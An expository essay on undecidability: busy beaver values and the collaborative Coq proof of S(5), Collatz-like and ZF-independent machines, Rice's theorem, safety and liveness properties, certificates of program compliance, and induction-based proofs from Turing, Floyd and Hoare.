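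So S eventually exceeds 2^n, n! and every other function a program can compute. If a computer can apply a rule of the form "a program of this size that has run for this long will never stop", the rule is wrong about at least one program of every size beyond some point.

We can still approach S(n) from below. In *Busy Beaver Updates*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests running all the n-state machines in parallel. Each time one halts, its running time is a new lower bound, and eventually the last one to halt will do so. But we can't know that this has happened without a proof that each of the machines still running will run forever.

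### How the fifth value was settled

Mathematicians have found those proofs for up to five states. The last column of the table shows how many machines a computer-checked proof of each value had to cover.

| States | S(n) | Possible machines | Machines examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6,561 | 61 |
| 3 | 21 | 4,826,809 | 5,417 |
| 4 | 107 | 6,975,757,441 | 858,909 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 181,385,789 |

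Predictions in this field have a poor record. In 1963 Radó called the case of four states "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published its value in 1983, although for the last undecided machines he relied on reading long printouts of their runs until he was satisfied that none would halt. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. The year before, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A computer can confirm this quickly, so S(5) was known to be at least that large. To show that it was no larger, someone had to prove that every five-state machine still running after that many steps never halts.

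In 2022, Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration for this purpose called bbchallenge. Most contributors had no academic position, and many never met. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), software that checks every step of a formal proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof for human readers.

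To avoid checking all 16.7 trillion machines individually, the proof starts with a machine that has no rules. Whenever a run reaches an empty place in the table, the proof branches into every way of filling that place. If a machine runs forever without reaching its remaining empty places, one verdict covers every way of filling them. The proof also introduces new states in a fixed order, so it does not examine the same machine under different state names. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt. All but 183 of those halted in short simulations, and the rest needed longer runs of up to 47,176,870 steps.

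The other 133,005,895 machines run forever, and each needed a proof that it does. The collaboration wrote programs called deciders, each of which always stops and outputs "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". The Coq proof passes each machine from one decider to the next until one outputs "halts" or "does not halt".

| Method | Machines shown to run forever |
|---|---|
| Loops | 126,994,099 |
| Short strings on either side of the head | 6,005,142 |
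| Lists of repeated words | 6,577 |
| Finite automata | 23 |
| Weighted finite automata | 17 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Same proof as a closely related machine | 24 |

The loop decider accounts for more than 95 percent of them. It looks for machines that return to an earlier configuration or repeat the same moves further along the tape, like the two-rule machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. It records the state and the scanned symbol at each step and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. If the head is in the same place at the start of both occurrences, the machine is in a cycle. If the head is at the same end of the visited tape both times, with only blank squares beyond, the pattern will keep repeating as it moves outwards.

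The next four methods deal with machines that do not loop in either way. Each method describes a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it, so the machine can never halt. This set, called an invariant, may contain many configurations that the machine never reaches, as long as it is simple enough to check. The methods describe the set in different ways. For example, one lists the short strings that may appear near the head, and another describes the tape as a few words, each repeated some number of times. For the methods that use automata, simple machines that recognise patterns in text, contributors found the 40 descriptions beforehand, and Coq only has to verify that each one works.

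No decider settled the last thirteen machines, so contributors proved by hand that each runs forever. One of these, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps and then enters a loop. A computer taking 10^18 steps per second would need over 10^26 years to reach the loop. The proof for another, Skelet #17, took a separate article and almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

Now that we know S(5) is 47,176,870, we can tell that Skelet #1 never halts because it is still running after that many steps, although its loop begins far later. This shortcut couldn't help the collaboration, which had to settle Skelet #1 and every other machine before it knew S(5). The collaboration gained certainty about a result that no person could check by reading. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121-line file that contains the definitions and the statement of the theorem, and can rerun the rest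 of the proof in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

### Six states and Antihydra

With six states, even the halting machines are out of reach of ordinary simulation. Writing the best lower bound requires a notation for towers of powers, in which 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10) and 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens. In 2010 the record was about 7.4 × 10^36,534 steps, and in 2022 it passed 10↑↑15. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page that the collaboration keeps up to date, mxdys found the current champion in June 2025. It halts after roughly

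10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.10))

steps. To read this, start with a tower of about eight tens. Then take a tower of tens whose height is that number, and then another tower whose height is the result.

Nobody can run such a machine to its end. Researchers instead describe the tape as blocks of repeated symbols and prove rules for how the block lengths change. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that this lets a simulator replace a great many steps with one. The number of steps could still certify in principle that the machine halts, but the usable evidence here is a proof.

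About 33 billion six-state machines need a verdict. On 30 October 2026, 608 were still undecided, counting equivalent machines once. The number had been 964 in early September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, attributes much of that month's progress to the growing use of AI solvers. Some of the remaining machines look far harder than the rest, because whether they halt depends on a difficult question about numbers. The best known is Antihydra, which mxdys singled out in June 2024. A contributor called Racheline soon worked out what its six states compute:

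```
h = 8, c = 0
repeat until c = −1:
    if h is even, add 2 to c; otherwise subtract 1 from c
    add half of h, rounded down, to h
```

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and those of c begin 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9. Antihydra halts exactly when c reaches −1, which happens if the odd values of h ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. The program resembles the Collatz problem, which has been open for decades and asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1. *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* (2013) had already found that record-holding machines usually behave in a Collatz-like way, which makes the resemblance less surprising.

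Almost everyone who has studied Antihydra expects it to run forever. If the values of h were odd or even at random, c would be a random walk that goes up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability. Let P(n) be the probability that c ever reaches −1 from n. Then

P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2),

and since P(−1) = 1 and P(n) approaches 0 as n grows, the solution is P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(n+1), or about 0.618^(n+1). Using the short program instead of the machine's own steps, contributors have followed Antihydra through 2^38 rounds, by which time c was above 2^37. On this model, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* calculates, the remaining probability of halting is a decimal that starts with more than 28 billion zeros.

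This is not a proof, because a fixed rule determines the values of h, and nobody has proved that odd and even values stay roughly in balance. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can assign probability 1 to a machine halting when it provably runs forever. As of late October 2026, the question remained open. The same kind of reasoning predicts that a few similar machines will halt, and it gives one a 2 in 5 chance of halting. S(6) will stay unknown until someone determines whether each of these machines halts.

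### Programs that search for a counterexample

Researchers came across Antihydra by going through machines, but we can also write a program so that whether it halts depends on a famous conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This program looks for an exception:

```
n = 4
repeat:
    if no prime p ≤ n/2 has n − p prime, stop
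    add 2 to n
```

Consider a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For n = 10 it finds 3 + 7 and goes on to 12, where it finds 5 + 7. Each test takes finitely many steps, so the program eventually reaches an exception and stops if the conjecture is false, and runs forever if it is true. The whole program is easy to understand, but nobody knows whether it halts.

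A very small Turing machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. In 2016 Adam Yedidia built one with 4,888 states, which Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. Leng (2024) reported using the proof assistant Lean to verify a 27-state version in *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, and a verified version now needs only 25. If we knew S(25), we could in principle settle the conjecture by running that machine for S(25) steps. In practice, S(25) is far too large for that, and any proof of its value would have to establish whether the Goldbach machine halts.

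Pérez-Acle used this program to show how little we can learn from a bounded test. His version performs a forbidden operation if it finds an exception. He tested it with budgets from 10 steps to a million, and every test permitted it. These verdicts were correct, since the program does nothing forbidden within a million steps. But mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10^18, and the program takes at least one step for each even number. Any test of up to about 2 × 10^18 steps would therefore permit the program whether or not the conjecture is true. A proof of the conjecture would show that the program never performs the forbidden operation.

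The same method works for any conjecture that a single counterexample would refute, provided the counterexample can be checked in finite time. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, has an equivalent form of this kind, and a preprint of September 2026 gives a 120-state machine for it. The method does not apply directly to the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no single number could refute it.

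### Machines that the usual axioms cannot settle

Nobody has a proof that the Goldbach machine runs forever, but someone may find one. For other machines, we can show that no proof exists in a given axiom system. Most of mathematics can be derived from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. A program can list every proof from these axioms and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, meaning that its axioms lead to no contradiction, this program never halts. But proving in ZF that it never halts would amount to proving in ZF that ZF is consistent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that the program runs forever.

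Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave an explicit machine of this sort with 7,910 states. It relies on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who says that the usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove the statement but has not published a proof of this. Later machines do not depend on his claim, because they search directly for a contradiction in the axioms. Stefan O'Rear reduced the number of states to 748 in the same month, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Three more machines followed between 13 and 21 October 2026, two of them found with the help of ChatGPT. The smallest listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* has 215 states and comes with a proof in Rocq by Vladimir Reshetnikov, who used the AI model Claude to formalise it. Adding the axiom of choice, which gives the system ZFC,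 does not change which machines one can prove run forever.

ZF, if consistent, therefore cannot prove the value of S(215). If ZF proved that S(215) equals some number b, it could also prove, from a trace of the 215-state machine's first b steps, that the machine was still running after them. These two results would imply that the machine never halts, which ZF cannot prove. The smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20. After the records of 2025, he wrote in the comments to *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his estimate, whatever it had been.

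These results concern particular axioms and do not show that anything is absolutely unknowable. S(215) is a definite whole number, and some program prints it. If we add to ZF the axiom that ZF is consistent, we can prove that the 215-state machine runs forever. But the larger system leaves undecided whether some other machine halts, as does every consistent extension whose axioms a program can list. Similarly, repairing one gap in the sound checkers of the first section always left another. The theorem does not resolve the philosophical question of whether mathematicians could keep finding and justifying new axioms indefinitely.

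If a machine halts, a record of its run proves it, and even weak axiom systems can check such a record. So if someone showed that ZF cannot prove that the Goldbach machine halts, they would have shown that it never halts and that Goldbach's conjecture is true. The same result for Antihydra would show that Antihydra never halts. But nobody has shown this for either machine, and *At the Limits of Computability* calls it speculative whether the hard six-state machines are near the limits of the standard axioms. Deciding whether they halt may only require a better idea in number theory.

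## Which other questions about program behaviour meet the same limit?

A program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and deletes a file if it finds one, never deletes the file exactly when the conjecture is true. Any other computation can take the place of the search. Given a program M and an input w, consider this program:

```
run M on w, without letting M affect anything outside
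delete the file
```

Given any program M and input w, a computer can write a new program whose first line runs M on w and whose second line deletes a particular file. The first line runs M in an interpreter that skips every instruction with an outside effect, so M cannot delete the file itself. The new program therefore deletes the file exactly when M halts on w. A checker that decided, for every program, whether it ever deletes the file would also decide the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

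The second line could instead print a 1, crash the computer or send a message, and whether a program ever does any of these things is undecidable for the same reason. The construction also shows that no tool can find, without mistakes, every line of code that will never run, because the second line runs exactly when M halts. A well-known argument that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI uses the same construction.

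### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that covers all these questions: every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property depends only on what a program computes or does, so two programs that do the same things on every input, even at different speeds, either both have it or both lack it. For example, "returns the square of its input" is semantic, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does.

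The proof uses the same construction. Let Z be a program that runs forever on every input and does nothing visible, and suppose that Z lacks the property. Since the property is non-trivial, some program A has it. Given M and w, we build a program R that takes an input x, runs M on w as before, and then runs A on x. If M halts on w, then R behaves like A on every input and so has the property. If M never halts on w, then R behaves like Z and lacks it. We could therefore use a checker for the property to decide whether M halts on w. If Z has the property instead, the same argument shows that the opposite property is undecidable. The original property is then undecidable too, because swapping the answers of a checker for it would give a checker for its opposite.

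For example, let A be a program that returns the square of its input. Given any program M and input w, let R be the program that takes an input x, runs M on w, and then runs A on x. R returns x² for every x if M halts on w, and otherwise returns nothing. A program that could always tell whether another program computes squares could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist.

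As with halting, we can construct a program that a given checker gets wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets us write programs that use their own code. Our program runs the checker on its own code and then makes the report false. If the checker reports that the program has the property, the program behaves like Z, which lacks it; if the checker reports that the program lacks the property, the program behaves like A, which has it.

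Rice stated his result for programs that list sets of numbers, and for properties of those sets. Special methods will exist for particular programs, as he noted, but no general method can always tell correctly whether a set contains the number 7, for example. His first theorem implies that we can still confirm that it does by running the program until 7 appears. His conclusion that no general method can obtain "any information about the set" from such a program is therefore too strong if read literally.

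### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and many of these are easy to check. Some also constrain behaviour. If a language has only one instruction for deleting files, a program without that instruction cannot delete files. But a program may contain the instruction and never reach it, so finding the instruction does not show that the program deletes files.

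Rice's theorem also doesn't cover questions about the first T steps, because two programs that do the same things may do them at different speeds. Simulation can answer these questions, given the computing resources described earlier. The reduction from the halting problem fails for them because the constructed program deletes the file within T steps only if M halts in fewer than T steps, and whether M does so is also a bounded question.

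As with halting, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. People do prove that individual programs compute squares or never delete files.

Rice showed that the limit remains even if we allow only programs that always return an answer, although the proof for programs in general relies on ones that run forever. The same result holds for sets listed by programs that always return an answer, and it still holds if we allow only loops whose number of passes the program computes before entering them. Pérez-Acle gives a simple example. On input n, a program runs M on w for n steps and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always answers quickly, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when M never halts on w. Each run is finite, but confirming by simulation that every output is 0 would take infinitely many runs.

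### Safety and liveness

Undecidable properties differ in what we can learn about them by watching a program run. Computer scientists usually start by distinguishing safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the now-standard definition of liveness and a matching definition of safety.

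A run can be treated as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops. A property is then a set of runs.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation could bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

"Never deletes the file" is a safety property, because nothing the program does after deleting the file can undo the violation. The requirement that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time is also a safety property. "Eventually halts" is a liveness property, because a program that has not halted after a billion steps might still halt. Another liveness property is that every request to a server eventually receives a reply.

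Many requirements combine safety and liveness. A correct sorting program must never return a wrongly ordered list, which is a safety property, and must eventually return a list, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P splits in this way. The safety part contains every run whose finite beginnings can each be continued into a run in P. The liveness part contains every run that is in P or outside the safety part. A run belongs to both parts exactly when it is in P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. If a beginning can be continued into a run in P, that run is in the liveness part. If it cannot, all its continuations are outside the safety part and therefore in the liveness part.

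A finite observation can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property. It can confirm some liveness properties but not others. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but we cannot confirm that a server will reply to every request by watching it, because more requests may come. To tell these cases apart, we need the logical form of the question.

### Counting quantifiers

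The three main questions about a program p can each be written in terms of something we can check by running p for a limited time:

- p halts on input x if there exists a t such that p stops on x within t steps;
- p never does the forbidden thing if, for all t, p has not done it within t steps;
- p answers every input if, for all n, there exists a t such that p answers input n within t steps.

"There exists" and "for all" are called quantifiers. The arithmetical hierarchy, which Kleene and the Polish mathematician Andrzej Mostowski developed independently in the 1940s, classifies questions by how many alternating quantifiers they need in front of a decidable condition. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one, since a single number can encode a pair. Questions with one "there exists" are at level Σ₁, and those with one "for all" are at level Π₁. A "for all" followed by a "there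 exists" gives Π₂, and the reverse order gives Σ₂. Negating a Π₂ question gives a Σ₂ question. For example, p fails to answer at least one input if there exists an n such that, for all t, p has not answered n within t steps.

The Σ₁ questions are exactly the semi-decidable ones, meaning that if the answer is yes, a search through t = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually confirms it. For Π₁ questions, the same search eventually confirms a no. The logician Emil Post proved in 1944 that a question is decidable exactly when both it and its negation are semi-decidable.

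At level Π₂, running a program may neither confirm nor refute a claim about it. Suppose a checker tests whether p answers every input by running it on 0, 1, 2 and so on, moving to the next input after each answer and counting the answers. If p answers every input, the count rises without limit, but even after a million answers the checker can't tell whether p will answer the next input. If p never answers input 57, the count stops at 57, but the checker can't rule out that p is slow on that input.

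The conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 is equivalent to a claim that a certain program halts on every input. The program takes a number n, searches for such a pair above n, and returns the first one it finds. Each answer shows that there is a pair above one particular n, but no finite number of answers proves the conjecture. No single counterexample could refute it either. If the conjecture is false, the program runs forever on some input, and watching it for a finite time cannot establish that.

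Pérez-Acle proves that no definition of "answers every input" can do without one of the quantifiers. Given any statement of the form "for all n, there exists an m such that Q(n, m)", where Q is decidable, we can write a program that searches for a suitable m on input n. The program answers every input exactly when the statement is true. If this requirement had a simpler form, every Π₂ question would therefore have one too, which is impossible.

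The gap between the levels would remain even if we had a device that answered every halting question. We could use it to find out whether a program ever does the forbidden thing, by asking whether a program that searches for a violation halts. But the diagonal argument applies again to programs that can consult the device, so we could not use it to decide which of those programs halt. Pérez-Acle shows that this harder halting problem reduces to the question of whether an ordinary program answers every input. To decide that, we would need a second device that answered halting questions about programs using the first. Circle-freeness, the property in Turing's central theorem, is at the same level, so it is strictly harder to decide than halting.

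### What evidence can establish about a program

So far the checker has only observed programs running, but it might accept other evidence, such as a mathematical proof. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 covers every kind of evidence that a procedure can check in finite time. He imagines a gatekeeper with one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden programs, where each entry must come with such evidence, called a certificate. If every safe program had a certificate, we could confirm that any safe program is safe by trying all possible certificates in turn. A class of programs therefore has certificates for all its members, and for no other programs, exactly when membership in it is semi-decidable. The theorem concerns whether compliance and violation each have such certificates under three requirements.

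The simplest case is the requirement that a program never perform a forbidden operation. If a program violates it, the number of steps before the operation occurs is a certificate of the violation. Compliance has no such certificates in general. A program that runs M on w and then performs the operation complies exactly when M never halts on w, so if we could confirm every case of compliance, we could confirm every case of running forever, which the first section ruled out.

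Confidentiality concerns a program that receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and publishes a sequence of values. It keeps the secret if it publishes the same complete sequence for both bits. An observer sees the values and their order, but not when they appear or whether a silent program has stopped. We can show that neither side is confirmable by using two programs:

- The first runs M on w and then publishes the secret. If M never halts, it publishes nothing for either bit, so it complies exactly when M never halts.
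- The second publishes a 0 straight away if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs M on w and then publishes a 0. If M never halts, one sequence contains a 0 and the other is empty, so it leaks the secret exactly when M never halts.

Confirming every case of compliance, or every leak, would again mean confirming every case of running forever. Some leaks are easy to confirm, for example if the program publishes a 5 for one bit and a 6 for the other in the same position. Leaks are difficult to confirm when one sequence stops short of the other, because a missing value may only be late. If we required only that the two sequences never disagree at a position both have reached, the requirement would be an ordinary prohibition, and we could confirm every violation. The result for confidentiality therefore depends on what counts as a leak, and Pérez-Acle restricts the result to the observer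 he describes.

His third requirement is that the program eventually answer every input. Again, two programs are enough:

- On input n, the first runs M on w for n steps. If M has halted by then, it loops forever, and otherwise it returns 0. If M never halts, it answers every input. If M halts after s steps, it fails on every input from s onwards. So it complies exactly when M never halts.
- The second ignores its input, runs M on w and then returns 0. It answers nothing if M never halts and everything if M does. So it violates the requirement exactly when M never halts.

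The table gives the results for these requirements, along with halting and a bounded prohibition for comparison.

| Requirement | Level of compliance | Can every violation be confirmed? | Can every case of compliance be confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on a given input | Σ₁ | No | Yes |
| Never performs the forbidden operation | Π₁ | Yes | No |
| Publishes the same values for both secrets | Π₂ | No | No |
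| Answers every input | Π₂ | No | No |
| Does not perform the forbidden operation within T steps | decidable | Yes | Yes |

Many safe programs have short proofs of safety, even where the table has a "no". But any sound system of certificates for safe programs leaves out infinitely many of them. If it left out only finitely many, we could add those to the system, and every case of compliance would be confirmable, which contradicts the "no".

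### Which requirements can be confirmed?

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 gives a general test for requirements that concern only a program's visible behaviour. The visible events are performing the forbidden operation, publishing a value and returning an answer. A finite record lists some of these events in order for finitely many inputs. A program matches the record if its behaviour on each of those inputs begins with the listed events. According to the theorem, a class of programs is confirmable exactly when some program can list a set of finite records for which the class contains all the programs that match at least one record, and no others.

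One direction is easy to prove. Given such a list, we can run a candidate program on the inputs in every record, dovetailing the runs, and confirm membership as soon as the candidate matches a record. The other direction relies on two conditions that every confirmable class must meet, and we can prove both using the halting problem.

If a program is in a confirmable class, then any program that does everything it does and more is also in the class. Suppose instead that p is in the class but q, which does everything p does and more, is not. We can build a program that behaves like p while running M on w in the background, and switches to behaving like q if M halts. This program is in the class exactly when M never halts on w. If the class were confirmable, we could confirm that M runs forever on w, which no general method can do.

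Some finite part of a member's behaviour must also be enough for membership. Suppose p is in the class but no finite part of its behaviour is enough. We build a program that copies p while running M on w in the background, and falls silent forever once M halts. On input n, before doing anything visible, it also checks whether M halts within n steps. If M halts, the program therefore produces only finitely many visible events, on finitely many inputs, and is outside the class. If M never halts, the program behaves exactly like p. Again, the program belongs to the class exactly when M never halts.

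To produce the list, we write, for each finite record, a program that performs the events in that record and nothing else. We then test all these programs with the procedure that confirms membership, and list the record of each program it accepts.

The test can be applied to Z, the program from the proof of Rice's theorem that never does anything visible. Every program does at least as much as Z, so any confirmable class that contains Z must contain every program. If some programs meet a requirement and others violate it, the side that contains Z therefore cannot be confirmable. Z is on the complying side of a prohibition and on the violating side of a requirement to answer. Rice's theorem establishes that at least one side of every such requirement is not confirmable, and we can identify one such side by checking where Z falls, although the other side may not be confirmable either.

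Rice came close to this test in 1953. He described how to confirm that the set a program lists has a given property, by waiting until it contains one of a listed series of finite "key sets". He conjectured that every confirmable property of such sets can be confirmed this way. The result is now part of the Rice–Shapiro theorem, named after him and the mathematician Norman Shapiro. The theorem is usually stated for the functions that programs compute. It implies that a semi-decidable property holds of a function exactly when it holds of some finite part of that function. Pérez-Acle's version also covers actions that are not part of a program's answer, and the order of events. This is a modest extension, since we could record those actions as outputs, but it makes the theorem apply directly to rules about conduct.

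### How to word a requirement

Based on the test, Pérez-Acle advises anyone who needs certificates of compliance to word the requirement so that a program complies by visibly doing something, and nothing it does later can undo that compliance. His examples include publishing a signed statement before acting and calling an audit routine on a specified input. He says other requirements need a different approach, such as accepting only some of the compliant programs, controlling programs while they run, or setting a time limit.

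A small change in a rule's wording can change what simulation can confirm. Suppose the rule is "on input 0, make a log entry before changing anything". We can confirm every case of compliance, because a record that begins with the log entry proves it. We can't confirm every violation, because a program that has done nothing so far might still make the entry. Now suppose the rule is "on input 0, never change anything without having made a log entry". We can confirm every violation, because a change without a log entry is visible as soon as it happens. But a program that does nothing now complies too, so we can no longer confirm every case of compliance.

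The advice has two limitations. A finite record covers only finitely many inputs, so we could not confirm even the first wording if it said "on every input" instead of "on input 0". And a requirement we can confirm may not be the one we care about. A log entry shows that the program wrote it, but the program may still delete the file afterwards. To rule that out, we need evidence about everything the program will do later, which a proof can supply for some programs.

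## How can a finite proof cover an unbounded run?

Consider a program that sets x to 0 and then adds 2 to x at every step, forever. Does x ever equal 7? A million simulated steps take x to 2,000,000 without it ever being 7, but by themselves they tell us nothing about later steps. A proof takes two lines:

- x is even at the start, because 0 is even;
- if x is even before a step, x is even after it, because an even number plus 2 is even.

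So x is even after every step, and it never equals 7 because 7 is odd. This is a proof by induction on the number of steps, and we can check it without running the program. The second line is about an arbitrary step, so it covers infinitely many steps. The condition "x is even" is an invariant because it holds at the start and every step preserves it.

Another argument, that x has passed 7 by the fourth step and only grows after that, fails on a real computer. A 64-bit variable that goes past its largest value, 2^64 − 1, usually starts again from 0, so x does not stay above 7. It does stay even, because 2^64 is even. Some machines instead hold an overflowing variable at its largest value, which is odd, so we would need the invariant "x is even or equals 2^64 − 1". In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Tony Hoare listed both conventions, along with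 one in which the program never completes the overflowing operation. He warned that a proof based on one convention may not hold on a machine that follows another.

x is never 7, but we can't prove this directly by induction, because 5 satisfies the claim and adding 2 to 5 gives 7. We can rule out 5 only because we know that x is always even. Induction often needs a condition stronger than the claim itself, and finding that condition is usually the hard part.

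Suppose a program adds 1 to a counter at every step and deletes a file when the counter reaches 1,000,001. For a million steps it is as harmless as the first program. No invariant can rule out the deletion, because it happens. If we try "the counter is at most 1,000,000", the induction fails when the counter is exactly 1,000,000, which shows us where to look. Pérez-Acle used a similar program as a control for his Goldbach tests. It searched for an exception to the false claim that every square is below one million. It failed the bounded test at step 1,001, but would have passed a test of 1,000 steps.

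### Turing's proof that a routine stops

Turing gave one of the earliest proofs about a program. He presented it on 24 June 1949 at the Cambridge conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. His paper, *Checking a Large Routine*, compares the task to checking a long addition. Someone who has only the numbers and the final total must check the whole sum in one sitting, because each column can carry into the next. If the sheet also shows each column's total, the checker can take the columns one at a time. Turing wanted programmers to supply similar intermediate claims about their routines, so that a checker could verify each claim separately and in any order.

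His example computes n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, using only addition. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, rewrote it for Why3, a modern verification tool. One of his versions stays close to Turing's flowchart:

```
r = 0, u = 1
while r < n:
    v = u, s = 1
    while s ≤ r:
        add v to u, add 1 to s
    add 1 to r
```

The outer loop's invariant is u = r!, and the inner loop's is u = s × r!. The inner loop starts with s = 1 and u = r!. Each pass adds another r! to u and 1 to s, so the inner invariant still holds. When the inner loop ends, s is r + 1, so u is (r + 1) × r!, which is (r + 1)!. Adding 1 to r then makes u = r! true again. When the outer loop ends, r is n, so u is n!.

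This shows that the routine gives the right answer if it stops. To show that it does stop, Turing asked the programmer for a quantity that falls continually and vanishes when the machine stops. We now call such a measure a ranking function. It must fall at every step and be unable to fall forever. For his own version of the routine, he suggested

2^80 (n − r) + 2^40 (r − s) + k,

where k is a small number that marks the current place in the routine. Within a pass, k falls from one place to the next. When the routine starts a new outer pass, r − s rises by 1 and k rises by 4, but n − r falls by 1, so the total falls by 2^80 − 2^40 − 4. The weights are powers of 2^40 because Turing had a machine with 40-bit words in mind. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, argues that it was probably the Manchester Mark 1. Turing added that a programmer could choose the quantity so that it also limits the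 remaining running time.

The talk had little influence. In the discussion, the physicist Douglas Hartree objected that "induction" was a misleading word for what Turing was doing. Wiedijk calls this criticism absurd from a modern point of view. According to Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, the American computer scientist Robert Floyd rediscovered Turing's idea eighteen years later.

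Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart. For each command, he required that if the proposition on the way in is true, so is the one on the way out. Induction on the number of commands executed then shows that every proposition is true whenever the program reaches it. To prove termination, he showed that every step decreases something "which cannot decrease indefinitely". Floyd credited these ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn.

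Hoare turned the method into rules for program text. In today's notation, {P} c {Q} means that if P is true before command c runs, and c completes, then Q is true afterwards. His rule for loops is that if {P and b} c {P} holds, then so does

{P} while b do c {P and not b}.

We can apply the rule to the first program, rewritten so that it stops if x reaches 7:

```
x = 0
while x ≠ 7: add 2 to x
```

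Let P be "x is even". The body preserves P, so if the loop ended, x would be both even and equal to 7. This is impossible, so the loop never ends. A statement of the form {P} c {Q} does not show that c halts, because it holds for any Q if c, like this loop, runs forever. In the terms of the previous section, invariants prove safety properties, and we need ranking functions for liveness properties such as halting.

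### A loop that always ends but has no time limit

The values of a ranking function do not have to be whole numbers. Consider this loop, in which x and y start as whole numbers and a user decides at each pass which line to carry out:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    either subtract 1 from y
    or subtract 1 from x and set y to any whole number
```

The loop always ends, however large the user makes y. To prove this, we compare pairs (x, y) in lexicographic order, as a dictionary compares words, looking at x first and at y only if the x values are equal. Every pass makes the pair smaller, because either x falls or x stays the same and y falls. The pair can't get smaller forever, because x never rises and can fall only finitely many times. After x falls for the last time, y goes down by 1 at every pass until it reaches 0.

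If x starts at 1, the loop ends within y passes. If x starts at 2, no limit fixed in advance is enough. Suppose we set a limit of T passes for a loop that starts with x = 2 and y = 1. In the first pass, the user can lower x to 1 and set y to T, which allows another T passes, or T + 1 in all. So no bounded test, however large the bound, can establish that this loop always ends, although a one-paragraph proof can.

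The example also shows that no ranking function with whole-number values exists for this loop. If such a function started at M, it could fall at most M times, so the loop could make at most M passes. Turing's first choice of measure in 1949 was an ordinal, a kind of number that extends the whole numbers past infinity. For this loop, the ordinal would be ωx + y, where ω is greater than every whole number. He also gave the version with powers of 2 for readers who preferred something "less highbrow". It works because a 40-bit variable can't exceed 2^40 − 1, so if y has only 40 bits, 2^40 x + y falls at every pass of our loop.

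### How tools search for invariants

People can find the invariants in these examples by hand, but Floyd saw that a program might do part of the work. The programmer would mark the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop with propositions, and a verifying program would fill in the rest. Later tools try to work without the programmer's propositions. We can compare three methods on the program that adds 2 to x forever, treating x as an integer of unlimited size.

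Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in the 1970s and later proposed it for embedded software whose failure could endanger lives (Cousot and Cousot, 2001). In its simplest form, each description is an interval. Suppose a loop starts with x at 0 and adds 2 on each pass. The interval for x is [0, 0] at first, then [0, 2], [0, 4], [0, 6] and so on. When a bound keeps moving like this, the analyser replaces it with infinity, a step called widening, because the interval would otherwise never settle. The interval becomes [0, ∞). Adding 2 to any number in [0, ∞) gives another number in [0, ∞), so the analyser has found the invariant "x is at least 0" and can stop.

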